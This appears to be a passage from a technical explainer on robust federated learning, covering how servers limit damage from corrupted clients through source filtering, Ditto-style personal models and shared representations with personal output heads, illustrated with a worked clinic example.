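Stripelis and colleagues assume that even corrupted clients report test results truthfully, and they leave the case where clients' data differ to later work. In that case, the method would become a majority vote. In the original clinic example, a model at 1 has an average loss of 1.6 over all ten clinics and a model at 5 has one of 6.4, so the model at 5 would get less weight. An honest hospital that never sees a certain disease would also get less weight, because its model would fail on cases of that disease.

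### More examples from each source

If honest clients all have the same distribution, their differences come only from chance, and chance differences shrink as each client collects more data. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a server can then approach the best possible model as long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupted. Their algorithm works on the datasets themselves:

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
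2. Keep a source if it is within a threshold of at least half of the others.
3. Train one model on all the data from the sources that remain.

Since honest sources are in the majority, any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source, and adding it can do only limited harm. With m examples at each source, the excess loss for typical models is at most of order

1/√((n − f)m) + (f/n)/√m

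up to logarithmic factors. The term on the left is the error of a model trained on all the honest data, and the one on the right is the cost of corruption. Both vanish as m grows. The algorithm does not need to know f.

The server must keep track of which source each example came from. For any method that merges the data first, Konstantinov and colleagues construct a case in which f of the n sources are corrupted and a perfect model exists, but the method's error exceeds (f/n)/(8(1 − f/n)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. With two corrupted sources in ten, this threshold is 3.1 per cent, and larger datasets do not reduce it. Plain averaging with one full step per round is equivalent to training on merged data, so the result applies to it too.

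Adding examples to each source reduces the error that corrupted sources can cause without standing out, but adding sources does not if the corrupted fraction stays the same. Suppose the honest clinics all have the same true value, and single readings have a standard deviation of 2. With four patients per clinic, the clinics' averages have a standard deviation of 1. If a fifth of the clinics each add 1 to their averages, they do not stand out, but they shift the overall average by 0.2, whether there are ten clinics or a thousand. With 400 patients per clinic, the standard deviation of the averages falls to 0.1, and a shift of that size in a fifth of the clinics moves the overall average by only 0.02.

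The lower bound confirms this for classification. For any method and any number of sources, there is a distribution and an attack that make the error exceed (f/n)/(8m) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. If the corrupted share is fixed, only more examples per source (a larger m) can bring this bound towards zero. The bound is small, at 0.025 per cent when a fifth of the sources are corrupted and each source has 100 examples. The lower bound falls as 1/m and the upper bound as 1/√m, so the exact effect of corruption on classification error remains an open question.

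Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that an honest party gains by sharing its data even when some of the others are malicious, but this depends on how many are. Using the theorem's constants and ignoring logarithms, the bound with two corrupted sources in ten is about 5 per cent lower than for a party training alone. With three in ten, it is 28 per cent higher. These are upper limits, so sharing may still help with three corrupted sources, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

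None of this protects honest clients whose data follow a different distribution. In the original example, each clinic at 5 has a discrepancy of 8 from eight of the other nine clinics, so it fails the test in step 2. With more patients, it is even more certain to be excluded, because chance differences shrink and the server can lower the threshold. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao showing that when honest sources have different inputs but share a labelling rule, a server can robustly learn a separate model for each source, but not one model for all of them.

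### A model for each client

Ditto, a method from 2021, gives each client a personal model in addition to the shared one. The server trains the shared model θ as usual, with the mean or a robust rule. Client i then finds the personal model v that minimises

Lᵢ(v) + (ρ/2)‖v − θ‖²

The penalty is the same as in FedProx, but the client keeps v instead of sending it back. A clinic that holds a gets v = (a + ρθ)/(1 + ρ).

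Suppose the server uses the median, so θ = 1. With ρ = 1, the two clinics at 5 get personal models at 3, and their loss falls from 8 to 2. With ρ = 0.1, their models are at 4.64 and their loss is less than 0.1. A small ρ also limits damage from corruption. If two clinics report 101 and the server takes the mean, θ is 21. An honest clinic at 1 then gets a personal model at v = 11 with ρ = 1, but at 2.8 with ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0 each clinic trains alone, so corruption at other clinics can't affect its model, but it also can't benefit from their data.

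The best ρ depends on how much data a clinic has and how far the shared model θ is from the clinic's true value. If the clinic has m patients whose readings have variance σ², and that distance is D, the expected squared error is smallest at ρ = σ²/(mD²). Suppose σ = 2 and m = 4, so a clinic training alone has an expected squared error of 1. If D = 0.5, the best ρ is 4 and the error falls to 0.2. If D = 4, the best ρ is 1/16 and the error is 0.94, so an unusual clinic gains little from the others. The clinic also does not know D, so it has to choose ρ by testing on its few patients.

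### A shared representation with personal output layers

Clients can differ in their answers and still agree on which features of the input matter. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, divide the model accordingly. All clients share a representation, which turns an input into a list of features, and each has its own linear output layer, or head. In every round:

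1. Each client fits its head to one batch of its data, keeping the representation fixed.
2. It keeps the head fixed and computes the representation's gradient on another batch.
3. The server combines these gradients, with momentum, using a robust rule. The heads stay with the clients.

Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the label is c(x₁ + 2x₂), where c is 1 at eight clinics and 5 at the other two. One linear model cannot fit both groups. But if the clinics share a representation that computes x₁ + 2x₂ and each learns its own c, all ten fit their data perfectly. The honest clinics then have the same optimum, so the error floor disappears. The right representation is the same whichever clinics are honest.

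Toso and colleagues prove that the representation's gradient shrinks towards zero as training continues and clients use more examples per round. Unlike their earlier bound for a single shared model, this bound contains no lasting error from differences between clients.

The assumptions are demanding. A single representation must suit every honest client when paired with that client's own linear head, and training must start and stay close to that representation. Each client needs enough fresh examples in every round to determine its head, and must fit the head exactly.

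Rare data remain a problem because κ must also stay below a limit that depends on how well the honest clients jointly determine the representation. If the evidence about the least-supported part of the representation falls to a quarter, the permitted κ can fall to about a sixteenth. A feature that matters at only two clinics, like φ in the earlier example, therefore leaves little room for corruption.

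The experiments compared the divided model with a single shared model under the same robust rules, Krum and the trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing. The corrupted clients either made small hidden shifts or copied an honest client. With 50 honest and five corrupted clients per round, the divided model was 38 to 42 points more accurate on CIFAR-10. Under the copying attack with the trimmed mean, it reached 88.5 per cent, compared with 47.2 for the shared model. On FEMNIST, where each client is one writer, the divided model gained 19 to 22 points and reached about 92 per cent.

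The gain on CIFAR-10 overstates the effect on robustness. Each client had images from only two of the ten classes and was tested on the same two. A personal head only has to choose between those two classes, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, while the shared model has to choose among all ten. Part of the improvement would appear even without an attack. The comparison also leaves out clients that train alone, so it does not show how much clients gained from training together.

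In the third test, which has no such shortcut, models predict exam scores at 139 schools, with 20 honest and five corrupted clients per round. Personal heads lowered the squared error by 3.5 to 17.7 per cent, to about 0.63. Predicting each school's average score gave an error of 0.88. The gains are modest but better evidence that clients with different data can learn something in common despite an attack.

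The theory does not explain the results on images. In the theory, the error from limited data grows with the number of parameters in the representation divided by the number of examples per client. This ratio is large for CIFAR-10, where one layer of the network has 102,400 weights and each client had 500 training images.

### Clients with little data or none

A shared representation reduces what a client must learn, but the client still has to learn its head from its own data. The part of the prediction error bound due to fitting heads shrinks only with the client's own examples, however many honest clients take part. The representations in the experiments produce 64 features, so a client with fewer than 64 labelled examples cannot determine a linear head without some further constraint. A phone with ten examples may predict more accurately with a shared head, even one that fits its data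 imperfectly.

Personal models also cannot correct errors in a client's own data. If a hospital has swapped two labels throughout its records, its personal model will learn the swap. A shared model trained mostly at other hospitals might have exposed the mistake, because its predictions would differ from the recorded labels.

A new client with no labelled data cannot personalise a model. Under Ditto it receives v = θ, including all the shared model's neglect and corruption. With a shared representation it receives features but no head, because the other clients' heads never reach the server. If existing clients shared their heads, a new clinic in the earlier example would have to choose between c = 1 and c = 5. To choose well, it would need to know which clinics resemble it and which of those are honest.
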